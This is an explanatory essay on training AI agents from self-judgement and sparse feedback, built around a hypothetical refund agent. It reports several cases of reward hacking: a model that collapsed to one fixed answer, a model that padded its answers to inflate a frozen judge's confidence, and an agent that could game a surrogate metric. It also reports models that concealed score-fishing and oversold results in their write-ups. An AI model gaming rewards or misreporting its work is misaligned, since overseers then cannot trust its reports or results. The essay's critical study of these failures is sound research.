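They measured the gap on mathematics problems with models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, collecting 128 answers to each question. For the smallest models, nearly every way of asking for a verdict gave no positive gap, although these models solved a fair number of the problems. For larger models, the gap as a fraction of the remaining room for improvement grew with the computing power used in their initial training. Asking for a score with written reasons worked more reliably than asking the model to label the answer "Correct" or "Incorrect".

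Most models had no gap on questions that depend on recalling a fact, which makes sense because a model that doesn't know when a treaty was signed has little to check a date against. Repeated self-improvement also stopped working within a handful of rounds, as the gap fell to about zero, whatever the model's size, and the answers became less varied. These models were from 2024 or earlier, and stronger ones may start with a larger gap, but selection among a model's own answers will still run out of differences to select on.

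### Scoring against a written rubric

A rubric replaces "Is this good?" with narrower questions. For a refund message, the questions might be whether it states the amount, identifies the card and makes no promises that Finance hasn't approved. A model can answer these more reliably than it can rate the whole message.

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan and colleagues (2024) had a Llama 2 model write four answers to each request and score each out of five, with points for qualities such as relevance and clarity. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers formed a preference pair for training, and the trained model then wrote and judged the next batch. Over two such rounds, the rate at which an AI judge preferred the model's answers to GPT-4 Turbo's rose from 9.9% to 20.4%. The answers also more than doubled in length, and this version of the test did not correct for the judge's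 known bias toward long answers, so some of the gain may come from padding.

Another weakness of rubrics is that a model trained on its scores could earn most of the reward for work that isn't good enough to use. Epoch AI graded leading models by hand on tasks from its own work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best two models met 65% of the rubric's requirements on average, yet Epoch would have rejected or revised their work on every task. The researchers suspect that the models met the easier requirements. In research planning, for example, the models suggested promising directions but struggled to design feasible experiments.

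Models are also weaker judges of work that has no clear right answer. When METR had models score philosophical arguments, the models did worse than people, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its researchers considered none of the designs useful. Self-grading would be most valuable for work like this, which lacks automatic checks.

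### Majority vote as a stand-in for the right answer

Majority voting needs no written verdict. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used it to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, without giving it the correct answers. Each training step has four parts.

1. The model attempts 16 problems, 32 times each.
2. A program finds the most common final answer to each problem.
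3. Every attempt that ends in that answer gets a reward of 1, and every other attempt gets 0.
4. Reinforcement learning updates the weights, and the updated model supplies the next votes.

The vote works because right answers agree with each other, while wrong ones tend to differ. A model that solves a problem in only 40% of its attempts may still give the right answer more often than any single wrong answer.

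At its peak, this training roughly doubled the model's average score on three competition tests it hadn't practised on. With two of the three training sets, it did about as well as training on the true answers. With the third, a set of 17,398 problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps at 75% of the score that training on the true answers eventually produced, then collapsed. Accuracy also collapsed with one of the other sets when training continued beyond two passes through the problems.

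The reward jumped just as accuracy collapsed, so anyone watching only the reward would have thought that training was improving. The model had begun to write a nearly random string of tokens followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the problem. All 32 attempts gave the same answer, so all 32 got full reward. Shafayat and colleagues point out that giving one fixed answer to every problem is an optimal strategy under this reward.

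The method can also train a model on the questions it has to answer. In *TTRL* (2025), short for test-time reinforcement learning, Zuo and colleagues more than doubled the same Qwen model's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination by training it on the exam's questions without their answers. In Shafayat and colleagues' version, training on the test questions also improved the accuracy of the majority vote, so the model did more than learn to repeat its original majority answers.

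It's less clear how much any of these models learned. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several kinds of reward and tested it on 500 mathematics problems. Rewards based on the true answers raised its score by 29 points, rewards based on majority votes raised it by 27, and random rewards raised it by 21. Random rewards often produced no gain in other model families. Much of the gain probably came from bringing out habits that this model already had, so we shouldn't expect the same from a refund agent built on another model.

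### Confidence as a reward

Voting requires short answers that a program can compare, which rules out letters and reports. A model's confidence is available for any text. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, used a measure called self-certainty,

self-certainty = average over the answer's tokens of KL(uniform ‖ P(next token)).

Here KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The uniform set gives every possible token the same probability, so self-certainty is zero when the model's probabilities match it, and high when the model puts nearly all the probability on a few tokens. The model writes several answers to each problem, and training favours those with higher self-certainty than the rest.

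Rewarding a model for confidence in its own answers helps if it tends to be surer of its right answers than its wrong ones. On mathematics benchmarks, this worked about as well as training with the correct answers, and it led to larger gains in writing code, which the training didn't include. But a confident mistake gets a higher reward than a correct answer the model is less sure of. For a customer letter, the reward might favour stock phrases, since they are easy to predict.

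### Lessons that the model writes for itself

A written lesson can contain more information than a vote or a confidence score. In *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026) had models play two simple games without telling them the rules. In Frozen Lake, the player crosses a small grid while avoiding holes. In Sokoban, the player pushes a box onto a target. Each round of learning had four steps.

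1. The model plays, and the system saves the moves and the game's written responses, such as a note that the player hit a wall.
2. The same model reads the saved games one at a time and adds general lessons to a growing list.
3. A frozen copy of the model receives the lessons and acts as teacher. The student sees only the game so far and writes its next move.
4. Training brings the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's, and the updated student plays the next round.

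This is self-distillation with the lessons as the extra information. Training reduces the average over tokens of

KL( P_student(next token | game so far) ‖ P_teacher(next token | lessons, game so far) ).

The trainer needs only records of past games, not a working copy of the game. That would suit a refund desk, which can save its conversations but can't replay them. The table shows the percentage of new maps that the models solved.

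| Model and game | Source of experience | Without it | In the prompt | Trained into the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, Sokoban | Saved games, unedited | 7.5 | 10.9 | 7.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, Sokoban | Its own lessons | 7.5 | 18.2 | 21.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Frozen Lake | Lessons from the larger Qwen3-4B | 7.3 | 18.0 | 22.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Frozen Lake | Its own lessons | 7.3 | 23.8 | 31.1 |

The written lessons were essential, because training on the unedited games barely helped. The smaller model also learned more from its own lessons than from a stronger model's, perhaps because the stronger model's strategies were too advanced for it. Results improved with further rounds, and the smaller model's responses in Frozen Lake shrank to about 70% of their original length. Its ability to follow general instructions hardly changed.

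The new information came from the game, though, and not from the model's judgement alone. The game's responses were immediate and always true, and the grids were tiny. The one in Frozen Lake was three squares by three, with two holes. The method also doesn't check whether a lesson is correct before training the model on it. If a customer thanks the refund agent for money that went to the wrong card, the agent might write down that customers don't mind which card it uses.

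### Why the same mistakes survive the review

Suppose a customer bought a kettle with a list price of $50 at a 20% discount. The right refund is $40, but the agent often forgets the discount. When it reviews a $50 refund, it is likely to forget the discount again and approve the payment. A reader commenting on the forum post *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* gives the general reason. A judge in effect answers the question itself and compares the two answers, and two copies of one model are more likely to agree than two different models.

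A simple model shows what this does over time. Let p be the share of attempts that arrive at $40, with all the others at $50. The judge works out the refund afresh, with the same chance of being right, and accepts an attempt if the amounts match. If training then copies the accepted attempts exactly, the share of right answers becomes

p² / [p² + (1 − p)²].

| Right answers at the start | After round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
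|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56% | 62% | 72% | 87% | 98% |
| 44% | 38% | 28% | 13% | 2% |

Training an agent on its own verdicts reinforces whichever answer it already gave more often. If that answer is right in most kinds of cases, average accuracy rises at first, but the right answer disappears in the rest. After a few rounds, the agent gives the same answer every time in a given kind of case, the judge always agrees and the gap is zero. This explains the early rise and the plateau that Song and colleagues found. The collapse in Shafayat and colleagues' experiment went further, because the trained model also stopped distinguishing one question from another.

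Models may also prefer their own work for reasons unrelated to its quality. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) cites studies in which models remained biased towards their own judgements, and those of related models, after the researchers accounted for quality. It suggests that a model might like its own writing style. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which more capable models showed no less self-preference, and sometimes more.

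Epoch AI found the same preference in current models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work, and none met the standard for employees on any task. In research tasks, the models relied on their first attempts and preferred their own output to better human work. A refund agent with this bias could discard a supervisor's correction, the best learning signal it gets, and keep its own draft.

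A model can also misread its own results. In one task that Hong, Burnham and Bye describe, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. If the same model had reviewed the work with the same misunderstanding of the set-up, it would probably have accepted the finding.

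In another test, the write-up was less accurate than the model's own reasoning. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as Hübotter and colleagues' self-distillation, a method neither model had seen. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain after Epoch adjusted for its slower training, and Claude Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance.

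Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Their transcripts show that they recognised this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left its repeats out. Both models also oversold the novelty of the methods in their write-ups. Basing training rewards on such reports would teach models to write flattering ones.

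### Separate judges, records and audits

A different model used as judge shares fewer of the agent's mistakes. Song and colleagues found that the gap grew when a stronger model did the judging and shrank when a stronger model wrote the answers. A separate judge therefore becomes less useful as the agent catches up with it. The judge should also come from a different model family, since related models share some of the bias.

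Freezing the judge's weights stops it from drifting with the agent, but leaves its faults in place for the agent to find. Zhao and colleagues used a frozen copy of the original model to score confidence. After about 100 updates, the model in training had learned to add a second, already solved problem to its answers, which raised the frozen copy's confidence and ruined accuracy. This didn't happen when the judge changed during training. Kongsilp's frozen model for reading customers' reactions also failed to prevent a decline. A frozen judge is safest when it is used for short periods of training and checked against real results again before the next one.

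Checking against records addresses the shared mistakes more directly, because records contain information that the agent's reasoning doesn't. A program that checks refunds against the order record will block the $50 refund however confident the agent is. The judge should also see the full log of the agent's actions, since the agent's summary may leave out mistakes. Epoch's researchers found the repeated training runs by looking beyond the write-ups.

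A human audit can cover some of what is missing from the records. If a supervisor checks 50 accepted lessons a week, about one will be bad when the overall rate is 2%, and about ten when it is 20%. This is enough to notice a serious decline, but not a rise from 2% to 4%. At ten minutes each, the checks would take a little over eight hours a week. The supervisor should choose the lessons at random, because checking only the cases that the agent marks as doubtful would miss the forgotten discounts, which the agent is sure of.

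Weekly checks may come too late if one night of bad training can ruin the agent, as it did in several of Kongsilp's simulations. Shafayat and colleagues recommend stopping early, using a small set of problems with known answers to find the point where accuracy peaks. The shop could keep 200 closed cases whose refunds staff have confirmed, never train on them, and test every new version on them before release. Owen and Bye warn that having to check all of an AI's research reduces the value of using it. A fixed test set requires much less checking, but it has to change whenever the refund policy does.

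## How much a model can learn from one success or failure

Even if the shop could judge every refund case correctly the moment it closed, the agent would learn little from each one, because a verdict of right or wrong contains very little information and may come only after hundreds of steps.

### The information in a yes-or-no result

Information theory measures how much a result reduces uncertainty. The unit is the bit, which is the information in the toss of a fair coin. If the agent succeeds with probability p, one result carries on average

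H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits, a quantity called entropy. It peaks at 1 bit when p is 50%. At 1%, a success is a big surprise worth log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits, but 99 results in 100 are failures worth 0.014 bits each, so the average is only about 0.08.

Language models get most of their knowledge from another kind of training, in which they predict the next token of an existing text and are then shown the right one. An answer to which the model gave probability p provides log₂(1/p) bits of information.

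| Success rate | Bits from a pass-or-fail result | Bits from seeing the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 10.0 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 6.6 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 3.3 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.47 | 0.15 |

A pass-or-fail result gives a model more information than seeing the correct answer only when the model already succeeds more than half the time. A model that starts at one success in 100,000 attempts must improve tenfold four times to reach even a 10% success rate. If each tenfold improvement takes about the same amount of computing, reinforcement learning gives the model less information than correct answers would for most of the training.

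The right-hand column assumes that someone supplies the answer. As *sft v rl* (2025) points out, a model that has to find successes by itself loses this advantage. At a 1% success rate, it needs about 100 attempts to find one success and gain the 6.6 bits.

Each result also takes a lot of computing to produce. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord compares reinforcement learning with next-token training, where each token provides at most 16 bits of information, and about 3 once training is well under way. A model solving a hard reasoning problem may write more than 10,000 tokens before it gets a verdict, so reinforcement learning provides less than one bit per 10,000 tokens. Ord guesses that a long agent task takes a million tokens, which would lower the rate to less than one bit per million. For the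 longest tasks, he estimates that next-token training provides roughly a million times as much information for the same amount of computing.

Ord stresses that these are upper limits, and that a model may learn less than it receives. Graded scores for partial success could carry more than one bit. Much of what a model learns from next-token training is nearly worthless, such as the wording of a hasty comment in an online discussion.

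### One wrong step in 200

Suppose the agent takes 200 steps on a complicated product return. At step 60 it mistakenly opens the older of the customer's two orders, then processes that order competently for the remaining 140 steps. The case scores 0, so plain reinforcement learning makes all 200 steps less likely, including the 199 good ones.

Repetition can correct this. Over many attempts, harmless steps occur in successes as well as failures, and their pushes up and down tend to cancel out. Opening the wrong order keeps occurring in failures. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, give an approximate formula for how closely an update points in the ideal direction:

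alignment ≈ c / √(1 + ν/B).

Alignment is the cosine of the angle between the actual update and the ideal one, so 1 is perfect and 0 is useless. B is the number of attempts behind the update, and ν is the noise relative to the signal. The constant c is the alignment with unlimited attempts, which is 1 for plain reinforcement learning.

In the simplest version of the refund case, each of the 200 steps is a choice between two equally likely options and only one step decides the result, so ν is 199.

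| Attempts per update | Alignment |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 0.22 |
| 200 | 0.71 |
| 2,000 | 0.95 |

An ideal learner would need far fewer attempts. There are 400 possibilities (200 steps with two options each), and log₂ 400 is about 8.6, so nine well-chosen attempts could identify both the decisive step and the right option.

Wei and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, the upper limit on ν grows in proportion to the number of steps. Agents take many steps, averaging about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task in one set-up for the programming benchmark SWE-bench, cited in *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment. Zhang thinks giving every step the same score works tolerably for a single chain of reasoning, but that agents trained this way on long tasks can settle into safe, repetitive behaviour.

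### Several attempts at the same case

Differences in difficulty between cases add more noise. If the agent solves a hard case only one time in ten, a failure is weak evidence that it did worse than usual. GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same task, adjusts for difficulty by subtracting the group's average reward from each attempt's reward. With an average of 0.1, a failure scores −0.1 and a success +0.9. On an easy case with an average of 0.9, a failure scores −0.9. Because all the attempts start with the same customer and order, the agent's choices explain more of the difference between them.

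A model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all end the same way, so *UI-Mate* (2026), which trains agents to operate graphical interfaces, discards such groups. With eight attempts per group and a 1% success rate, about 92% of groups would contain only failures. At a 50% success rate, fewer than 1% of groups would contain only successes or only failures.

Comparing a group of attempts can also help to find the steps that mattered. In *Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a search agent summarises its work whenever its input gets too long, and cites the earlier steps that provided important evidence. The training program then looks for similar steps in other attempts at the same question. A step gets extra credit if it was cited in at least two successful attempts and no failed ones. If it was cited in at least two failed attempts and no successful ones, the penalty can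 be larger. A step cited in both kinds of attempt gets no extra credit.

With this method, a model with 8 billion weights scored 8.5 percentage points above the best competing method on a benchmark of difficult searches, and a model with 32 billion weights scored 5.6 points above the best competing method. The benchmark has only 83 questions, so these gains amount to about seven and five questions. The method also assumes that each step contributes independently to the result. That is doubtful at a refund desk, where checking the policy helps only if the agent has opened the right order.

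In live work, an agent usually gets only one attempt at each task. If the shop compared each result with the desk's average success rate, a failure on a hard case would count against the agent as heavily as a failure on an easy one.

### Why a few bits can be enough

Reinforcement learning on language models works much better than this arithmetic suggests, sometimes with visible gains after only tens of updates. A likely reason is that its few bits concern only what matters, such as whether a refund is correct, whereas next-token training teaches a model to predict every detail of a text, most of which has no bearing on that. Updates to steps that don't affect the verdict cancel out on average, so training mostly changes the steps that do. Models usually learn more from reinforcement learning than from imitating every token of their successful attempts, which would be surprising if the number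 of bits were decisive.

An experiment on very small updates supports this explanation. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 7 billion weights on school mathematics problems by adjusting only 13 numbers (26 bytes). Reinforcement learning raised its accuracy from 76% to 91%, while adjusting the same 13 numbers to imitate written solutions raised it only to 83%. They suggest that a model imitating a solution has to store both its useful and its incidental features, because nothing in the training separates them.

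The gain may be smaller than it looks. Another table in the paper, which uses a baseline from earlier work, lists the same model at 88.2% before training, which would make the gain less than four points. Across six mathematics benchmarks, though, training 13 numbers raised the average from 40.3 to 50.1, while training all the weights raised it to 55.2. Morris and colleagues also note that this family of models may have seen similar problems before, so the training may have brought out skills the model already had.

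Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* reaches a similar conclusion with somewhat larger updates. In one of its experiments, a model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 problems, which supplied at most 320,000 bits of information. The smallest standard adapter for that model has 3 million weights, more than enough to store that information, and training only the adapter worked as well as training the whole model.

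This explanation also implies that a few bits can make a capable model use a good habit more often, but can't teach it a language or any large body of facts it lacks. Verdicts on refunds could train the agent to check the date of every order, but they would be a very slow way to teach it a new returns policy that it could simply read. The cancelling also takes many attempts, which a small shop may not have. Ord suspects that reinforcement learning produces deep skill in the tasks it covers, but fewer of the unplanned abilities that came with next-token training.

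### Estimating the chances of an unfinished case

One way to learn more from each result is to train a second model, called a critic or value function, to predict the chance of success from a half-finished attempt. Suppose the critic predicts an 80% chance of success for the refund case until the agent opens the wrong order, and 20% from then on. The case fails, and the table shows three ways to score its steps. Plain scoring subtracts the desk's average success rate, also 80% here, from the result.

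| Step | Plain scoring | Result minus estimate before the step | Change in estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–59, routine | −0.8 | −0.8 | 0 |
| 60, opens the wrong order | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.6 |
| 61–199, routine | −0.8 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 200, sends the refund; case fails | −0.8 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

Scoring each step by the change in the critic's estimate picks out step 60 from just one attempt. But this method relies entirely on the critic. If the critic's estimate doesn't drop after the wrong order, the method penalizes the wrong step, and more attempts don't remove this bias. Subtracting the estimate from the actual result is safer but less precise. Most systems that use a critic combine the two methods.

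Wei and colleagues compared critics with group comparison in more than 1,200 training runs, including 96 with language models. Critics generally did better than group comparison when each update used few attempts. In mathematics, group comparison matched or beat critics at between 256 and about 1,000 attempts per update. For agents working in a computer terminal, it caught up only at about 2,000, the largest number tested, though these results come from one training run per setting. After counting the compute used to train the critic, the researchers found that it was worth having mainly when total compute was small.

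A refund desk with 300 cases a day is in the range where critics helped. However, the critics in these experiments saw information that the agent didn't, including the reference answer in mathematics. *Le Critique* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) measured how much such information helps. In its Sudoku task, the agent filled in one cell per turn while the critic could see the solved grid. Training with this critic worked better than training with an ordinary critic or with group comparison. It also worked best in three other experiments, with two or three runs of each, but the size of the gain varied considerably.

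The shop's critic could use a refund decision that staff had already confirmed. It couldn't use a complaint the customer made later in the same case, because the agent's actions may have caused it, and the conditions Venkatraman and colleagues set for avoiding bias rule out such information. Self-distillation from user replies doesn't have this restriction.

### Scoring each step

If a reliable judge marked every step right or wrong, 200 steps could provide up to 200 bits of feedback instead of one. Reliable marks are hard to get. Math-Shepherd, a 2024 method that Zhang describes, restarts a solution from each step, has the model finish it several times, and marks the step correct if enough of those attempts reach the right answer. This works for mathematics, but nobody can restart a live refund case from step 60.

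The alternatives need fewer restarts or none. AgentPRM trains a critic on how its estimates change from one step to the next, and its developers reported eight times better sample efficiency than with finishing the task repeatedly. Another method has a language model judge each turn, and its developers reported a pass rate more than 6% higher on τ-bench, the simulated-shop benchmark. They also added mathematics problems to the training, so the judge may not account for the whole gain.

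A judge can also reread a finished case and imagine what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Zhang regards such judgements as guesses unless someone checks them against real reruns, and proves that a written record may not show whether an action helped or hurt. Suppose an agent handling phone calls offers a voucher whenever a customer sounds angry, and every case ends well. The voucher may have kept the angry customers from leaving. Or they may have been content without it, and a voucher would have offended the calm customers. The transcripts, which don't show who sounded angry, would be identical in both situations.

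### Using stored attempts again

Older reinforcement learning systems, such as those that learned Atari games, stored their attempts and trained on them many times, a technique called experience replay. Replay could help a model learn more from results that were hard to obtain, though it adds no new information about the tasks. Value-based methods, which choose actions by their estimated value, can learn from old attempts, but they still need extra design work to work with language models, according to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026).

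Replay assumes that old attempts are still relevant to the current model. A program can correct for changes by weighting each old attempt by

P_new(attempt) / P_old(attempt),

but small differences multiply over a long case. If the new model is 2% more likely to take each of 200 steps, the weight is 1.02²⁰⁰, or about 52, and that one case can dominate the update. *Buffer Matters* (2026) attributes part of the instability of replay to mixing attempts from model versions that behave differently.

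In *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO*, Yoo, Park and colleagues (2026) discard stored attempts above a certain age and add the rest to a full set of fresh attempts. They favour attempts whose reward was far from the group's average, such as a rare success. With models of three sizes, this did better on five mathematics benchmarks than GRPO without replay or with simpler kinds of replay. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies a similar idea to whole agent tasks, with a priority that declines with age. *ReFlow* (October 2026) still described stable and efficient replay for language models as an open problem.

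### An explanation instead of a number

A critic, a step score and a stored attempt still give the model only numbers. Stanford AI Lab's *RL Throws Away Almost Everything Evaluators Have to Say* compares this to a judge who likes a cake's chocolate but wants more cherries, and writes down only "4/5". A separate score for each layer would help the baker find the problem, but the baker still wouldn't know to add cherries.

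The lab's alternative is Feedback Descent. Lee, Boen and Finn (*Feedback Descent*, 2025) used it to improve prompts, drawings and molecules without changing any model's weights. The method repeats four steps.

1. A language model reads the best version so far and all the earlier feedback, and writes a new version.
2. An evaluator compares the two versions and picks the better one.
3. The evaluator also explains the choice and how to improve the result.
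4. The system keeps the better version and adds the explanation to the feedback, even if the new version lost.

In the molecule experiment, a simulator estimated how strongly each molecule would bind to one of six proteins. The table shows the average score, which also rewards drug-likeness (having properties typical of medicines).

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Independent tries without feedback | 8.13 |
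| Feedback Descent with "better" or "worse" only | 8.17 |
| Feedback Descent with explanations of other molecules | 7.81 |
| REINVENT, a reinforcement learning method for molecules | 8.90 |
| Feedback Descent with the right explanations | 9.91 |

A one-bit verdict was hardly better than no feedback, while explanations added 1.74 points. Feedback Descent needed on average 3.8 times fewer simulator runs than REINVENT, according to the Stanford AI Lab. When the researchers attached half of the explanations to the wrong molecules, scores on the three proteins they tested fell from 10.62 to 10.21, from 9.62 to 8.92, and from 10.19 to 8.75.

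Part of the advantage comes from extra knowledge, because the evaluator's explanations included chemical properties and comparisons with known compounds, which the one-bit version never received. The experiment therefore measures the benefit of the evaluator's knowledge as well as the benefit of putting criticism in words. It also improved molecules one at a time, rather than teaching the model a skill it could use elsewhere.

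At the refund desk, the same loop could improve the agent's written instructions. A supervisor's note that "you opened the older order" identifies one step out of 200, which provides log₂ 200 ≈ 7.6 bits, not counting the advice on what to do instead. The supervisor has to read the case closely enough to find the mistake. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their method relies on strong evaluators, which some fields may lack.

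## Business results that arrive late and have many causes

A supervisor can point to the agent's mistake, but sales, customer retention, profit and court judgments are closer to what a business wants. They are also very hard for a model to learn from, because they arrive late, outside causes affect them, and the situation can't be replayed.

A repeat purchase can take three months, and by then the shop may have replaced the agent. Outside causes are a problem even when results come quickly. A reader may click on an advertisement within seconds, but the click depends on the picture, the price and the reader's mood as well as the wording. Raymond Feng points out in a 2026 talk for AI Engineer that the shop also can't replay a conversation to see how the customer would have reacted to a different reply.

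A lost court case is hard to learn from because the judgment may take two years, the facts may have made the case unwinnable from the start, and the lawyer can't go back and try a different opening argument.

### Patel's "grindable" tasks

In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026), Patel argues that people underrate replay. AI developers usually ask whether a task is verifiable, meaning that someone or something can check the result. Patel thinks a task must also be "grindable", which means a model can make many parallel attempts in a simulator that always starts from the same point.

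Patel's main example is computer use, where an agent operates websites and applications as a person would. It's easy to check whether an agent ordered the right item from Etsy, yet Patel sees much slower progress in computer use than in coding. He gives several reasons, including a shortage of good visual training data, but emphasises that agents can't easily practise the same task repeatedly. Software projects are easy to copy, but Amazon would soon block a thousand agents practising at its checkout.

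Patel concedes that copies of common websites and applications may solve this, especially once AI can build them cheaply. He sees no similar solution for building a business, winning court cases, trading for profit or helping a candidate win an election. These tasks take months or years in the real world, and nobody can rerun an election repeatedly to find out which speech affected the result.

Patel is convincing about elections but less so about trading. A small trade barely moves the market, so a program can replay old news and prices and score many possible trades against them. This lets the model practise, though a strategy that fits the past may still fail later.

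Many similar cases can also partly substitute for replaying the same one. Cursor Tab gets only one reaction to each suggestion, but many of its 400 million daily requests resemble each other. Patel objects that Tab learns only which edits its users as a whole accept, and nothing about how a particular company works.

Simulators have faults, and a model can learn the wrong behaviour from them. Feng describes a training run in which network problems made about 10% of tool calls fail. Longer attempts ran into more failures, so the model's responses became shorter and shorter, although the reward didn't penalise length. A simulated jury or electorate would probably have far more faults than that network, and there are too few real trials and elections to find them all.

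### Thirty thousand customers per version

Suppose 5.0% of customers who contact the refund desk buy again within three months, and a better version of the agent would raise this to 5.5%. Of every 1,000 customers who deal with the better version, 55 would buy again, but 50 of them would have done so anyway. If the shop rewarded the agent for each returning customer, 50 of every 55 rewards would have nothing to do with the improvement.

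To find out which version is better, the shop can assign customers to the two versions at random. The number of customers it needs for each version is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two repeat-purchase rates. The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5% when the versions are equally good (the significance level). The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size (the power). For rates of 5.0% and 5.5%, n is about 31,000.

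The table shows how long it would take to gather enough customers for both versions. It compares one shop that serves 300 customers a day with a provider whose agent works in 5,000 such shops.

| Difference to detect | Customers needed | One shop | Provider with 5,000 shops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0% against 5.5% | 62,000 | 7 months | 1 hour |
| 5.0% against 5.1% | 1.5 million | 14 years | 1 day |

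Each comparison then needs another three months for the last customers' results. The shop would spend about ten months finding out which of two versions was better, without learning why. The provider would also have to wait the three months, but it would have enough customers almost at once. It should still spread the test over at least a week, because Monday morning's customers may differ from Saturday's.

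The provider also needs the shops' permission to combine their data, and the combined result is an average across all of them. A version that does better on average could still lose customers at a shop with an unusual refund policy, and that shop couldn't detect the loss from its own sales for months.

### Getting an answer sooner

Random assignment deals with outside causes such as holidays, price changes and rival shops, because they affect both groups alike on average. Any remaining difference comes from the agent or from chance. The method assumes that the version one customer gets doesn't affect how other customers behave. This assumption would fail if customers told each other that one version gives refunds more easily. It fails more seriously for a company like Lyft, because a driver sent to one passenger is unavailable to the next. Alternating between policies over time, as Lyft did,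 reduces this problem.

Other methods shorten the wait. Advertisers often have to deal with delayed conversions, which are purchases that follow an advertisement by days or weeks. If they counted everyone who hasn't bought yet as a failure, they would mislabel the slow buyers. They can instead estimate separately whether a customer will buy and how long buyers take:

P(bought by day t) = p × F(t).

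Here p is the chance that a customer buys within the three months, and F(t) is the share of those buyers who have bought by day t. If 2% of the refund desk's customers have bought again after 30 days, and 40% of returning customers have usually bought again by then, the estimate of p is 0.02 / 0.4 = 5%.

This assumes that the new version doesn't change when customers come back. Suppose it gives out vouchers that expire after 30 days, so that 60% of returning customers now come back by day 30. If the true rate is still 5%, 3% will have bought by then, and the formula will wrongly predict 7.5%.

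A surrogate index predicts the late result from one or more early measures. The shop first looks at past customers whose three months are over and works out

index = average repeat-purchase rate, given the early measures.

The shop then tests the new version, records only the early measures and compares the average index for the two versions. Suppose that 7% of past customers who never had to write a second time bought again, compared with 3% of those who did. With the old version, half of the customers write only once, so the average index is 5.0%. If the new version raises that share to 62.5%, the index rises to 5.5%. By the same formula as before, the shop needs only about 240 customers per version to detect this change, which it could collect in two days. However, it also needs data on a large set of past customers to establish the 7% and the 3%.

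Using the index in place of later purchases requires two assumptions besides random assignment. The new version must affect repeat purchases only through the early measures, and the link between those measures and later purchases must be the same as in the past. An agent that ends every refusal with "this decision is final" would break both assumptions. Fewer customers would write again, so the index would rise even as customers left.

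### Much more code, a few more releases

AI coding tools have already changed the link between an early measure and a later result. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The table shows their estimates of the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

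| Measure | Level after adoption, compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, while releases of finished software rose by 30%. The comparison is slightly unfair because only the commits figure includes agents that work alone. The researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for those agents, which can't release software directly, according to MIT Sloan's account of the study, Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* Without those agents, commits rose by 140%, still far more than releases.

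Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the work of reviewing changes and preparing releases, which people still have to do. They also found that the number of new apps across four app marketplaces had increased overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months hadn't risen in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them, and the data can't show which.

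A surrogate index built on data from before AI coding tools would have reflected how commits and releases used to rise together, so it would probably have predicted far too many releases. A coding agent rewarded for commits would have looked very successful.

### Training on clicks instead of purchases

*Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta used real commercial results to train a model that suggests new versions of an advertiser's text. Purchases were the result that mattered, but they were too rare and noisy, so the researchers used an earlier result, the click-through rate, which is the share of views that lead to a click.

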